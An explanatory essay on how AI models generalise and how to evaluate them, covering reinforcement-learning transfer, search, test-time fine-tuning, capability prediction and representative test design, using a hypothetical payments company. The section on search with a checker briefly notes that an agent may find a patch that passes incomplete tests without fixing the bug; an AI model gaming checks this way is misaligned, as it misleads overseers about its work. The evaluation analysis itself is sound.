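Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which the original training covered, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it improved pass@128 by up to 42 points, but only when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations. The model failed most attempts at these problems but occasionally solved them, a range the paper calls the edge of competence. The model had little to learn from easier practice problems, and it almost never solved much harder ones, so it got almost no reward to learn from.

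Zhang and colleagues call the rise in pass@128 a true capability gain, but the difference between gaining a capability and using an existing one more reliably is partly one of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%. If training raises its success rate to one in 50, pass@128 rises to 92%, even though the model could already find the solution. That is still a large practical improvement for a user who can make only a few attempts.

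The same team tested transfer to a new setting, for instance from word problems about zoos to ones about schools with the same underlying arithmetic. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up none of the original training data, or only 0.1%, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. When simple two-operation examples of the setting made up 1% of the original data (about 100 million tokens), the model improved even on problems with 20 operations. The payments company's in-house library holds far less text than that, though a larger model might need a smaller share.

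### Transfer from one subject to another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects the training covered and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in the subject its training covered and lost 23 elsewhere, while another gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects their training covered.

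The released models differ in many ways besides the subjects they were trained on, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive questions. None improved significantly on the other two areas taken together. Mathematics training helped with code, but training on mathematics or code made the model worse at knowledge-intensive questions. When the team repeated the mathematics training on a different base model, results outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so the losses are not inevitable.

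Other experiments showed more transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains of 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra on held-out tasks of the same general type. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes models trained in one of four domains and calculates a guaranteed level of performance in each of the others. It reports that nine of the twelve pairings improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning, while training on database queries transferred least. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues, because practice in mathematics can improve reasoning without supplying facts about medicine or law.

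*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved the model's mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems, even though chat prompts can't have taught it much mathematics. By contrast, rewards from an automatic checker soon stopped improving open-ended answers. The experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to coding agents that work for hours.

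The farthest transfer in these studies is therefore to another subject, and it is unreliable. Sun and colleagues often saw no benefit on problems that need a new method. A developer who wants better results on the payments company's tickets would do well to train the model on similar tickets, at a difficulty where it sometimes succeeds.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also do better on an unfamiliar task without any change to its training. The simplest method is to let it write out intermediate steps, check them and try again before it answers. Some systems also generate several answers and choose the most common one.

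Longer reasoning helps only if the model can do the individual steps and notice its mistakes. If it cannot do a step, it may just guess more as it writes more, as DeepSeek-R1 did when Sun and colleagues gave it harder matrix problems. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts helps only if the model's wrong answers are more scattered than its correct ones.

In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3's private games at maximum reasoning effort than with reasoning switched off. These games are probably the tasks furthest from the training data on which a benefit has been measured, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how far they are from Astra's training data.

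### Search with a checker

Where a program can check an answer, a system can try many candidates and keep one that passes. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, built such a system, GridCoder 2, for grid puzzles. It writes a small program that turns each example's input grid into its output grid, as follows:

1. A neural network proposes possible next instructions and gives each a probability.
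2. The system adds them to a queue of partial programs, picks the most probable one and runs it.
3. If the resulting grids match the target grids, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the network looks at the new grids and proposes the next instructions.

Ouellette trained the network on 14 tasks, such as flipping a grid or shifting its contents to the right. The test had seven tasks that combined the same operations in new ways, with ten puzzles for each task and three minutes per puzzle. He compared several methods, including *test-time fine-tuning*, which updates a model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers:

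| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| The same network without search | 10% |
| Older GridCoder, which searches without looking at intermediate grids | 43% |
| Test-time fine-tuning, model trained from scratch | 10% |
| The same, with flipped and rotated training examples added | 36% |
| Pretrained language model, with added examples but no test-time fine-tuning | 50% |
| Pretrained language model, with added examples and test-time fine-tuning | 90% |

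The network was the same with and without search, so search accounts for the rise from 10% to 80%. In this controlled test, search helped with new combinations of known operations, some of them much longer than any program in training.

GridCoder 2 could not supply operations missing from its language. Ouellette also tested it on the public ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, after adding some instructions and training tasks. Its language could express solutions to at most 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The system solved 83% of those 18, or 1.5% of the whole set.

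A general programming language removes most of this restriction but makes the search space far larger. Language models can narrow the search by writing the candidate programs. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that this approach did not clearly outperform brute-force search on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, where both scored in the 40% range. Models have since become much better at writing code.

The checker also has to reject wrong answers. Each grid puzzle comes with examples of the correct output, but a ticket at the payments company may come with no tests. If the company's tests miss some errors, a longer search gives the model more chances to find a patch that passes them without fixing the bug.

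### Updating the model on the task's examples

Ouellette's version of test-time fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on puzzles of the same general kind. The system trains it a little further on the solved examples in the new puzzle, storing the changes in a small add-on to the network. The updated model then makes eight attempts at the unsolved grid, and the system uses the most frequent answer.

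The results suggest that this method mainly helps a model use what it has already learned. The pretrained model improved from 50% to 90%, while the model trained from scratch reached only 10%. Pretraining probably included operations like those in the puzzles, such as reversing the rows of a table.

Some of the apparent generalisation came from the added examples. The original training tasks shifted objects to the right but never to the left, and the test included a left shift. Flipping a training example horizontally turns a right shift into a left shift, so the added examples brought that test task into the training distribution. The from-scratch model's score on it rose from 0% to 90%.

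*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes VARC, a system that trains on hundreds of thousands of generated examples and then updates itself on every test puzzle. The earlier training greatly improves its performance, so a headline score for such a system doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting to the new puzzle.

Ouellette measured a benefit only as far from the training data as new combinations of simple operations, and he found no good evidence that the method could teach a model a new kind of task. The method also needs several solved examples that share a rule, which a single software ticket rarely provides. The payments company could instead fine-tune a model on its past tickets, but that would help only with new tickets that resemble old ones.

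### Declining or asking for help

A system that can't solve an unfamiliar task may still be able to recognise this and pass the task to a person. *Coverage*, the share of tasks it attempts, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those tasks, together describe how well it does this. A system usually declines a task when its confidence falls below a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers coverage.

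Suppose the payments company tries a model on 100 familiar tickets. The model is confident about 80 of them and gets 76 of those right. Of the other 20, it gets 8 right. If it attempts all 100, coverage is 100% and the risk is 16%. If it attempts only the 80, coverage is 80% and the risk is 5%.

The company then keeps the same threshold for 100 tickets involving its in-house library. The model is confident enough to answer 60 of them and gets 39 right, so coverage is now 60% and the risk is 35%. Confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, since the model would have been wrong on 28 (70%) of the 40 tickets it declined. But the risk at this threshold is seven times the 5% measured on familiar tickets.

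The right threshold depends on how much work an error creates compared with a handover. If a wrong patch takes ten hours of engineers' time and handing over a ticket takes one, the model should hand over any ticket on which its chance of error exceeds 10%. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate on tickets of that kind, which the company has to check on a sample.

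Experiments have given mixed results on how well confidence holds up under distribution shift. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skill at the game but had learned the wrong goal.

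The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared ways of deciding when to do so. The best method ignored the agent's confidence and handed over with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because an agent still playing after a long time had probably missed the coin, and missing it did no harm. The second-best method handed over whenever the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random.

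Plaut describes even the best methods as only moderately successful. The benefit has been measured only for a familiar object in a new place, and a game agent's confidence may behave differently from a language model's. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also miss concept shift, because the inputs may not change.

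## Predicting results on an untested task from results on tested ones

Suppose the payments company knows a new model's scores on several public benchmarks and has to decide whether to give it tickets involving the in-house library. Running the model on a sample of those tickets would give the best evidence. If that is impossible, because the work doesn't exist yet or because each trial takes an engineer a week to set up, the company has to predict the result from the benchmark scores. To do so, it must assume a link between the tested and untested tasks. It can base that assumption on the record of earlier models, an analysis of what the tasks demand, or the tendency of benchmark scores to rise together.

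### Fitting a line across models

The simplest method uses models with scores on both tests. The evaluator plots each model's accuracy on the unfamiliar test against its accuracy on the familiar one and fits a straight line. If the line is y = 0.8x − 20, in percent, a new model that solves 75% of public issues should solve about 40% of the company's tickets.

This predicts a new *model's* result on a task, but only if other models have already been tested on that task.

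The best-known success of this kind of prediction is in image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and co-authors compared many image classifiers on pairs of datasets, such as the standard CIFAR-10 test images and a newly collected set of the same ten kinds of object. Accuracy was usually lower on the new images, but when the researchers plotted each classifier's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other, the points lay close to a straight line. (They first rescaled both axes, because a percentage point of accuracy is harder to gain at 98% than at 60%.) The pattern held across different architectures, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and for satellite images and wildlife photographs.

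The linear relationship was weaker in some of their tests, including certain kinds of artificial noise and a set of tissue images from different hospitals. The line can also predict poorly for a model unlike those used to fit it. OpenAI's CLIP, released the same year, learned from captioned images on the web. It recognised sketches far better than conventionally trained classifiers that matched it on ordinary photographs, so a line fitted to those classifiers would have badly underestimated its accuracy on sketches.

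Coding models' scores can also deviate from a linear trend. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well on the public problems collected by Deng and colleagues, but GPT-5 did clearly better on the private ones. Any line based on public scores would have predicted about equal private scores for the two models.

### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that passes one unfamiliar test will pass others. They used two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, and tested them on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on seven others. These included HANS, which targets models that rely on superficial cues, and PAWS, which has sentence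 pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

These are some of the accuracies after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2% | 78.6% | 50.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3% | 78.2% | 49.5% |
| OPT 13B | 95.3% | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 49.7% |
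| OLMo2 7B | 90.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4% | 61.4% | 54.8% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. A tester who used only one of these datasets would conclude either that the model generalised well or that it had learned nothing useful, depending on the dataset.

The table also shows that the accuracy of the line method depends on the target task. Across the seven models, SNLI accuracy correlates at 0.96 with MNLI accuracy, and a fitted line comes within 4 points of every MNLI score. The correlation between SNLI and PAWS is only 0.03, and the fitted line is almost flat and misses OLMo2 32B's PAWS score by 14 points. Seven models is a small sample, but both lines use the same SNLI scores, so an evaluator could not have told from those scores alone which line to trust.

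Two unfamiliar tests can appear related only because both follow the familiar score. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated a *partial correlation*, as follows:

1. They saved checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning and measured each one's accuracy on the familiar test and on all seven unfamiliar tests.
2. For each unfamiliar test *d*, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on that test from accuracy on the familiar one.
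3. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy. The difference is the residual, e_d = s_d − f_d(s_familiar).
4. They calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of unfamiliar tests.

Suppose the curves predict from a checkpoint's SNLI score that it will get 75% on MNLI and 65% on RTE, another of the tests, and it gets 79% and 68%. The residuals are +4 and +3. If checkpoints that beat the prediction on one test usually beat it on the other, the partial correlation is positive, and a good result on MNLI is evidence of a good result on RTE beyond the evidence from the SNLI score. If the partial correlation is negative, checkpoints that beat the prediction on one test tend to fall short of it on the other.

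Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the partial correlations between tests. The correlation between two tests could be strongly positive in one model and negative in another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and the choice of training dataset made no substantial difference.

The study covers one type of task and older models of at most about 30 billion parameters, so it can't show how current models behave. The researchers could not establish whether the models' earlier training data included the test sets. Some of the instability may be noise, because OPT stayed within about two points of chance on PAWS when trained on SNLI, and residuals at that level carry little information. The study compares checkpoints of the same model, so it doesn't rule out a useful line across different models, such as the one from SNLI to MNLI. It still gives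 the company a reason to use several unfamiliar tests and to expect conflicting results.

### Rating the demands of a task

To predict results on a task that no model has attempted, an evaluator needs a description of the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each test item by the level of various abilities it demands. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

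The method rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

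OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales, using written rubrics. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

The next step is to find a model's ability on each scale. For the natural-science knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the procedure was as follows:

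1. At each level of the science scale, keep only the items whose other demands are no higher than that level. This left 3,785 items in all.
2. Calculate the share of these items that the model answers correctly at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the shares.
4. Read off the level at which the curve passes 50%. This is the model's *ability*, which was 4.3.

Such a curve has the form

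P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand, a is the ability and k sets how steeply success falls. With a = 4.3, and k = 1 for illustration, the model would answer about 79% of items at level 3 and 33% at level 5. An ability of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that the model answers everything below that level.

A model's benchmark score depends on the mix of items, but its ability should not. Llama averaged 62% on the 3,785 items. If the benchmark contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, that average would drop below 40%, but Llama's ability and its share of correct answers at each level would stay the same.

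A model's 18 abilities form its *ability profile*, which can explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item has reasoning demands of 2 or less, while the hard OlymMATH items are around 4 and sometimes reach 5. Comparing these demands with the model's abilities would have shown in advance that its GSM8K score was a poor guide to its score on the hard OlymMATH items.

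### How well demand ratings predict success

For numerical predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each model instead of calculating the predictions directly from its ability profile. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Theirs takes an item's 18 ratings and its guessability, and returns the probability that the model will succeed. They compare it with a random forest that uses word embeddings of the question and with a small language model fine-tuned on the full text.

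They measured the predictions' AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If items with a predicted probability of 70% succeed 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 10 points.

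The averages over 15 models, which give more weight to the more accurate ones, were:

| What the predictor had not seen | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, word embeddings | AUROC, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, demand ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 4 points |

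The demand ratings ranked items no better than the fine-tuned model when random items were withheld, but they did better when the predictor was tested on an entirely new benchmark. The word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on the new benchmark, probably because the links they had captured between success and an item's topic or phrasing did not hold there.

An AUROC of 0.75 still leaves a quarter of success–failure pairs in the wrong order. The newer type of model was also harder to predict. When whole benchmarks were held out instead of random items, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses partly to a shortage of very hard items and partly to the many combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks don't cover. They expect broader coverage to restore most of the accuracy,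 but have not shown this.

Microsoft's article on the ADeLe method claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC on random items, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama and is not the share of correct predictions. On whole withheld benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama.

The payments company could rate its tickets on the same scales, but the scales would miss much of what makes those tickets difficult. They cover questions answered in text, with few long tasks that require tools, and none measures knowledge of a private library. If a ticket depends on an unwritten company rule, GPT-4o will rate only the text it sees, so it may give the ticket the same ratings as a public ticket with a different correct answer. The company would have to add its own scales, such as the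 number of in-house functions a fix involves, and fit them to results on some of its tickets.

### A single general factor

If benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together, one number per model might be enough for prediction. In the simplest version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

With α = 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, D, should score 73%, and a model 10 points below it should score 27%. With a few models' scores on a benchmark, an evaluator can estimate D and α and predict other models' scores on it.

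The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that this works because scores are highly correlated even across nominally different subjects. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. The index was also highly correlated with the logarithm of this time horizon until models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

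Like the line across models, the index can only predict results on a benchmark on which some models have already been tested, because the benchmark's difficulty is otherwise unknown. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about earlier statistical studies of benchmark scores in the supplement to their *Nature* paper. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found only one. Neither analysis predicts a numerical score on a new task.

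Whether the correlation extends to neglected tasks depends on its cause, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. Developers may work separately on many subjects before every release, for instance by buying training data for each. Scores would then rise together without any common ability, and a subject no developer had worked on might not improve at all. Alternatively, models may have some general ability that helps with every subject, in which case a higher index should also mean better results on the payments company's library tickets.

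Epoch AI reports some evidence for broad improvement. Models have become better at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers probably did not train them. On MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. By contrast, Sharma and Chopra found very low scores in esoteric languages, though those languages are awkward to program in as well as rare. Epoch AI considers the evidence less clear for tasks further from the training data and for tasks whose results are hard to check.

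Even if a general factor is real, an average score can hide differences that may matter to a buyer. Of the models trained on SNLI, OLMo2 32B averaged 70.2% over the seven unfamiliar tests and OPT 30B averaged 63.9%. OLMo2 32B scored higher on five of the seven, but OPT 30B led by 16 points on SciTail, a set of science questions. A company whose tickets resembled SciTail would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the average.

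The index also mixes results from different test conditions. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, outside sources generally don't test every model with the same harness. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt at combining benchmarks. The index is a reasonable starting point for predicting which of two models will do better across many varied tasks, but predicting one model's success rate on one unusual kind of ticket requires evidence about that kind of ticket.

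### Leaving out whole task families

All these methods need a check that resembles their intended use. If the company wants to predict results on a new family of tasks, it should test how well its method predicts results on families it has left out.

Withholding random items is too easy a test of a predictor. In the battery used by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 98.9% on the date-arithmetic benchmark and 27.2% on the chemistry one. A predictor that had only learned to tell these two benchmarks apart would do well at ranking their items by GPT-4o's chance of success, but this would not help it predict results on a third benchmark.

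In *leave-one-family-out* testing, the evaluator instead:

1. divides the tested tasks into families that differ in roughly the way the target differs from them;
2. removes one family completely, including near-copies of its items elsewhere;
3. fits the prediction method to the rest, making every choice about features and settings without the removed family;
4. predicts the model's results on the removed family and compares them with the actual results;
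5. repeats this for each family and reports all the errors, including the largest.

The payments company could treat its 20 teams as the families. It would use the results from 19 teams to predict the success rate on the remaining team's tickets, then repeat this with each of the other teams left out. If the predictions are usually within 5 points but miss by 30 for the two teams that use the in-house library most, the average error would understate the error on the cases that resemble the target.

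The number of families limits what this check can show. Zhou and colleagues had more than 16,000 items but only 20 benchmarks, so they could test the method on a new benchmark only 20 times. More items from the same benchmarks would reduce sampling error within each but would not increase the number of tests. The choice of families also matters, because leaving out one Python project at a time tests prediction for new Python projects and gives little reason for confidence in predictions about a payment system in Go.

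The evaluator should also compare the method with a simple alternative, such as predicting that the model will get its average score on every family. If a complicated method does no better, the evaluator has not found a useful link between the families.

A close fit to known scores does not show how accurately a method predicts scores on an untested task. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relates a model's average benchmark score in a domain, such as code generation, to how well the model predicts text written to cover that domain's concepts. Across many models, the fitted curves have an average squared error of 0.00151, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 percentage points. But this error was measured on scores used to fit the curves, and it could be much larger for a domain left out of the fitting.

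### Recording the prediction before the test

Leave-one-family-out testing uses existing results, so an evaluator who has seen them can adjust the prediction method until its predictions match. Predicting the results of a test that nobody has run yet prevents this.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposes *prediction evaluations* to assess how well people understand a model's generalisation. A developer, for example, receives the results of some initial tests and has to predict the results of others without running them. Chan's main example is a hypothetical licensing system:

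1. The regulator takes the tests that a developer has submitted and builds a new set, with more varied inputs but the same category of task.
2. It puts the developer in a monitored setting where the developer cannot run the new tests.
3. It describes the new tests in detail.
4. It asks whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. The developer submits its answers.
6. The regulator compares them with the model's actual results.

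If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator has reason to be more cautious. It could ask for wider testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block release until the developer's predictions improve. The same procedure works inside a company, with one group choosing the tests and another making the predictions.

The right comparison is not always 50%. If the model succeeds on 90% of the tests, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helps, because the evaluator can then calculate a Brier score:

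Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability of success, and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tickets. Someone who gives every ticket a probability of 0.7 scores 0.21. An engineer gives 0.9 to 60 tickets, of which the model solves 57, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which it solves 13. The engineer scores 0.12, so the engineer knew something about which tickets the model could solve.

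Overestimates and underestimates can do different amounts of harm. Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it. For the payments company, overestimating is worse because it leads to wrong patches. Chan points out that if a regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers have an incentive to overestimate everything. The regulator could respond by also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or by looking for consistent overestimates across several evaluations.

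Chan also gives reasons why prediction evaluations may not be worth running. It may be simpler to run a wider range of tests and rely on those results, even if some are surprising. If hardly anyone can predict test results well, the evaluations will not distinguish developers who understand their models from those who don't. And correctly predicting results on the new tests shows only that the developer can predict results on tests of that kind, which may still be unlike deployment.

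The payments company can try the method with little extra work. Before running the model on 60 random library tickets, it writes down a predicted range for the success rate, how it made the prediction and what it will do if the prediction is wrong. Suppose it predicts 50% to 65% from public benchmarks, and the model solves 15 tickets, or 25%. The result is 25 points below the predicted range, well beyond the sampling margin of about 11 points (normal approximation). The company should then use the measured rate for library tickets and stop predicting it from public benchmarks. If the prediction had been right, the company would have some reason to trust the method for the next in-house library that is new to the model.

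## Making test tasks resemble the tasks met in deployment

An evaluator has less to predict if the test consists of tasks like those the model will meet in deployment. Suppose the payments company wants an agent to maintain its software and can afford a test of about 200 tasks. It would then:

1. **Describe the deployment distribution:** which tickets the agent will receive, from whom, and what it will be able to read and change.
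2. **Divide the tickets into strata**, groups within which the agent's success rate should be fairly even, and estimate each stratum's share of the work.
3. **Draw tasks for every stratum**, at random where possible.
4. **Reproduce the conditions of real use**, including the context, the tools and the standard for accepting a patch.
5. **Reweight the results** so that each stratum counts according to its share of the real work.

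### Dividing the work into strata

The company sorts its tickets into small fixes, multi-file changes and changes that need undocumented context. A ticket of the last kind might ask to rename a database field when only two engineers know that a partner bank's nightly import depends on the old name.

Strata help only if the agent's success rate differs between them. Sorting tickets by product, such as refunds and invoices, would gain little if the agent handled both equally well. The engineers also have to sort the tickets before they see the agent's results. Otherwise they may explain away a failure by deciding that the ticket needed undocumented context.

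The engineers can estimate the shares by classifying a random sample of recent tickets, which takes little work because nobody has to run the agent. A sample of 200 gives each share to within about 7 percentage points.

Test tasks are easier to match to deployment for a ticket queue than for a general chatbot. Mukundan and colleagues write that a bounded workflow may allow a defensible model of the tasks the system will meet. For open-ended use, they recommend testing plausible scenarios and making narrower claims. They also recommend stating the boundaries explicitly, including the languages, interfaces, tools and model versions covered.

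### Where the tasks come from

Evaluators take tasks from four main sources:

| Source | Coverage | Privacy | Cost | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Work that people already hand over, in its real proportions | Serious risk, since logs contain customers' and employees' data | Cheap to collect, expensive to grade | Fast, because use changes with every new model |
| Surveys of occupations | Whole economy, in coarse categories | Little risk | Cheap, but someone still has to write the tasks | Slow, though new kinds of work appear late |
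| Experts' past work | Deep in a few fields | Clients' confidential material | High, since experts charge for their time | Moderate, as tools and rules change |
| Simulated workplaces | Only what the designers build | Little risk if the data is invented | High to build, lower to rerun | Fast once public, since developers can practise on them |

Deployment logs contain tasks in the right proportions but are hard to replay. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents to compare the hardware and software that serve a model, and fixed recordings suit that purpose. In a test of capability, however, a new model may answer the first message differently, and the user's recorded second message may then make no sense. Logs are therefore most useful as a source of opening requests.

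Surveys of occupations help to correct benchmark designers' tendency to choose tasks from their own work. According to *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated workplace, some earlier teams had picked tasks from their own computer histories, which favoured whatever matters to academics in computer science. Its designers started from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and looked for jobs that many people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched the tasks in agent benchmarks to O\*NET categories and found management and legal work substantially underrepresented. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of using a computer, two categories (research and education, and creative production) make up over 40% of the tasks, so an accounts department would have to reweight them heavily to match its own work. But surveys of occupations show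 how many people do a job, which can be a poor guide to how much of it they would give to an agent.

Experts who write test tasks can include demands of their work that no survey records. For *APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created long tasks that involve several applications. The experts' choice of tasks is also a source of bias, because people asked for a test task will probably prefer work with a clear result.

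The payments company's best source of test tasks is its own issue tracker. It needs a simulation only where a mistake would do real harm, such as on tickets that involve sending money.

### Reproducing context, tools and grading

To use a past ticket as a test, the company has to restore the code to its state before the fix and remove any later commits, or the agent may find the answer in the project's history. It should also use the ticket as it was worded on the day the work began, however terse, because engineers often add an explanation once they have found the cause.

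If the deployed agent will be able to ask an engineer what a field is for, the test should let it ask. A test that forbids questions will probably understate the agent's success on changes that need undocumented context. An agent can also gain context from earlier tasks. Most benchmarks start every task afresh, but *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses connected assignments, in which an agent can apply what it learned from earlier ones. The company should use whichever arrangement matches its own software.

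The tools used to run a model can affect its score as much as the choice of model. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks on building financial models in spreadsheets. According to a leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of them in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The difference is only 16 tasks against 8, so chance may explain part of it.

Finally, the test should apply the company's own standard for success. A patch can pass every automatic test and still be one no engineer would merge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes several stricter standards. FrontierCode 2.0, which consists of changes to open-source projects, gives a patch no credit if it fails any check marked as blocking. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a guardrail, however much of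 the task it completes. The payments company would want a similar rule for a patch that fixes a bug but exposes card numbers.

### Reweighting the software-maintenance score

Small fixes are the easiest tickets to turn into tests, so the company's first test contains far more of them than its real work does. The results are as follows:

| Kind of change | Test tasks | Share of test | Share of deployment | Success rate |
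|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 120 | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Multi-file changes | 60 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Changes that need undocumented context | 20 | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The agent's overall score on the test is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

With the deployment shares it is

0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 46%

The agent and its answers are the same in both lines. The score falls by 28 points only because the second line gives small fixes a third of the weight they have in the first line, and gives changes that need undocumented context five times the weight.

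A common measure of the precision lost to unequal weights is the *effective sample size*, where p is a stratum's share of deployment, q its share of the test and n the number of test tasks:

n / Σ(p²/q) = 200 / (0.04/0.6 + 0.09/0.3 + 0.25/0.1) ≈ 70

(The sum is 1 + χ², as in the theory of importance weighting.) The company ran 200 tasks but learned about as much as it would have from 70 tasks in the deployment proportions. For the margin of error, let sᵢ be the success rate in stratum i and nᵢ its number of test tasks:

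1.96 × √(Σ pᵢ² · sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) / nᵢ) ≈ 9.6 points

The deployment score is therefore 46%, give or take about 10 points.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the 20 tasks that need undocumented context. The agent solved four of them, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and such tasks make up half of the work. If the company adds 80 more tasks of this kind, the margin shrinks to about 5.5 points, compared with about 8 points if it adds 80 tasks in the old test proportions.

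The margin does not account for errors in the shares. If the true deployment mix were 27/30/43, the score would be 51%. The company can reduce this error by classifying more tickets, without running more tests.

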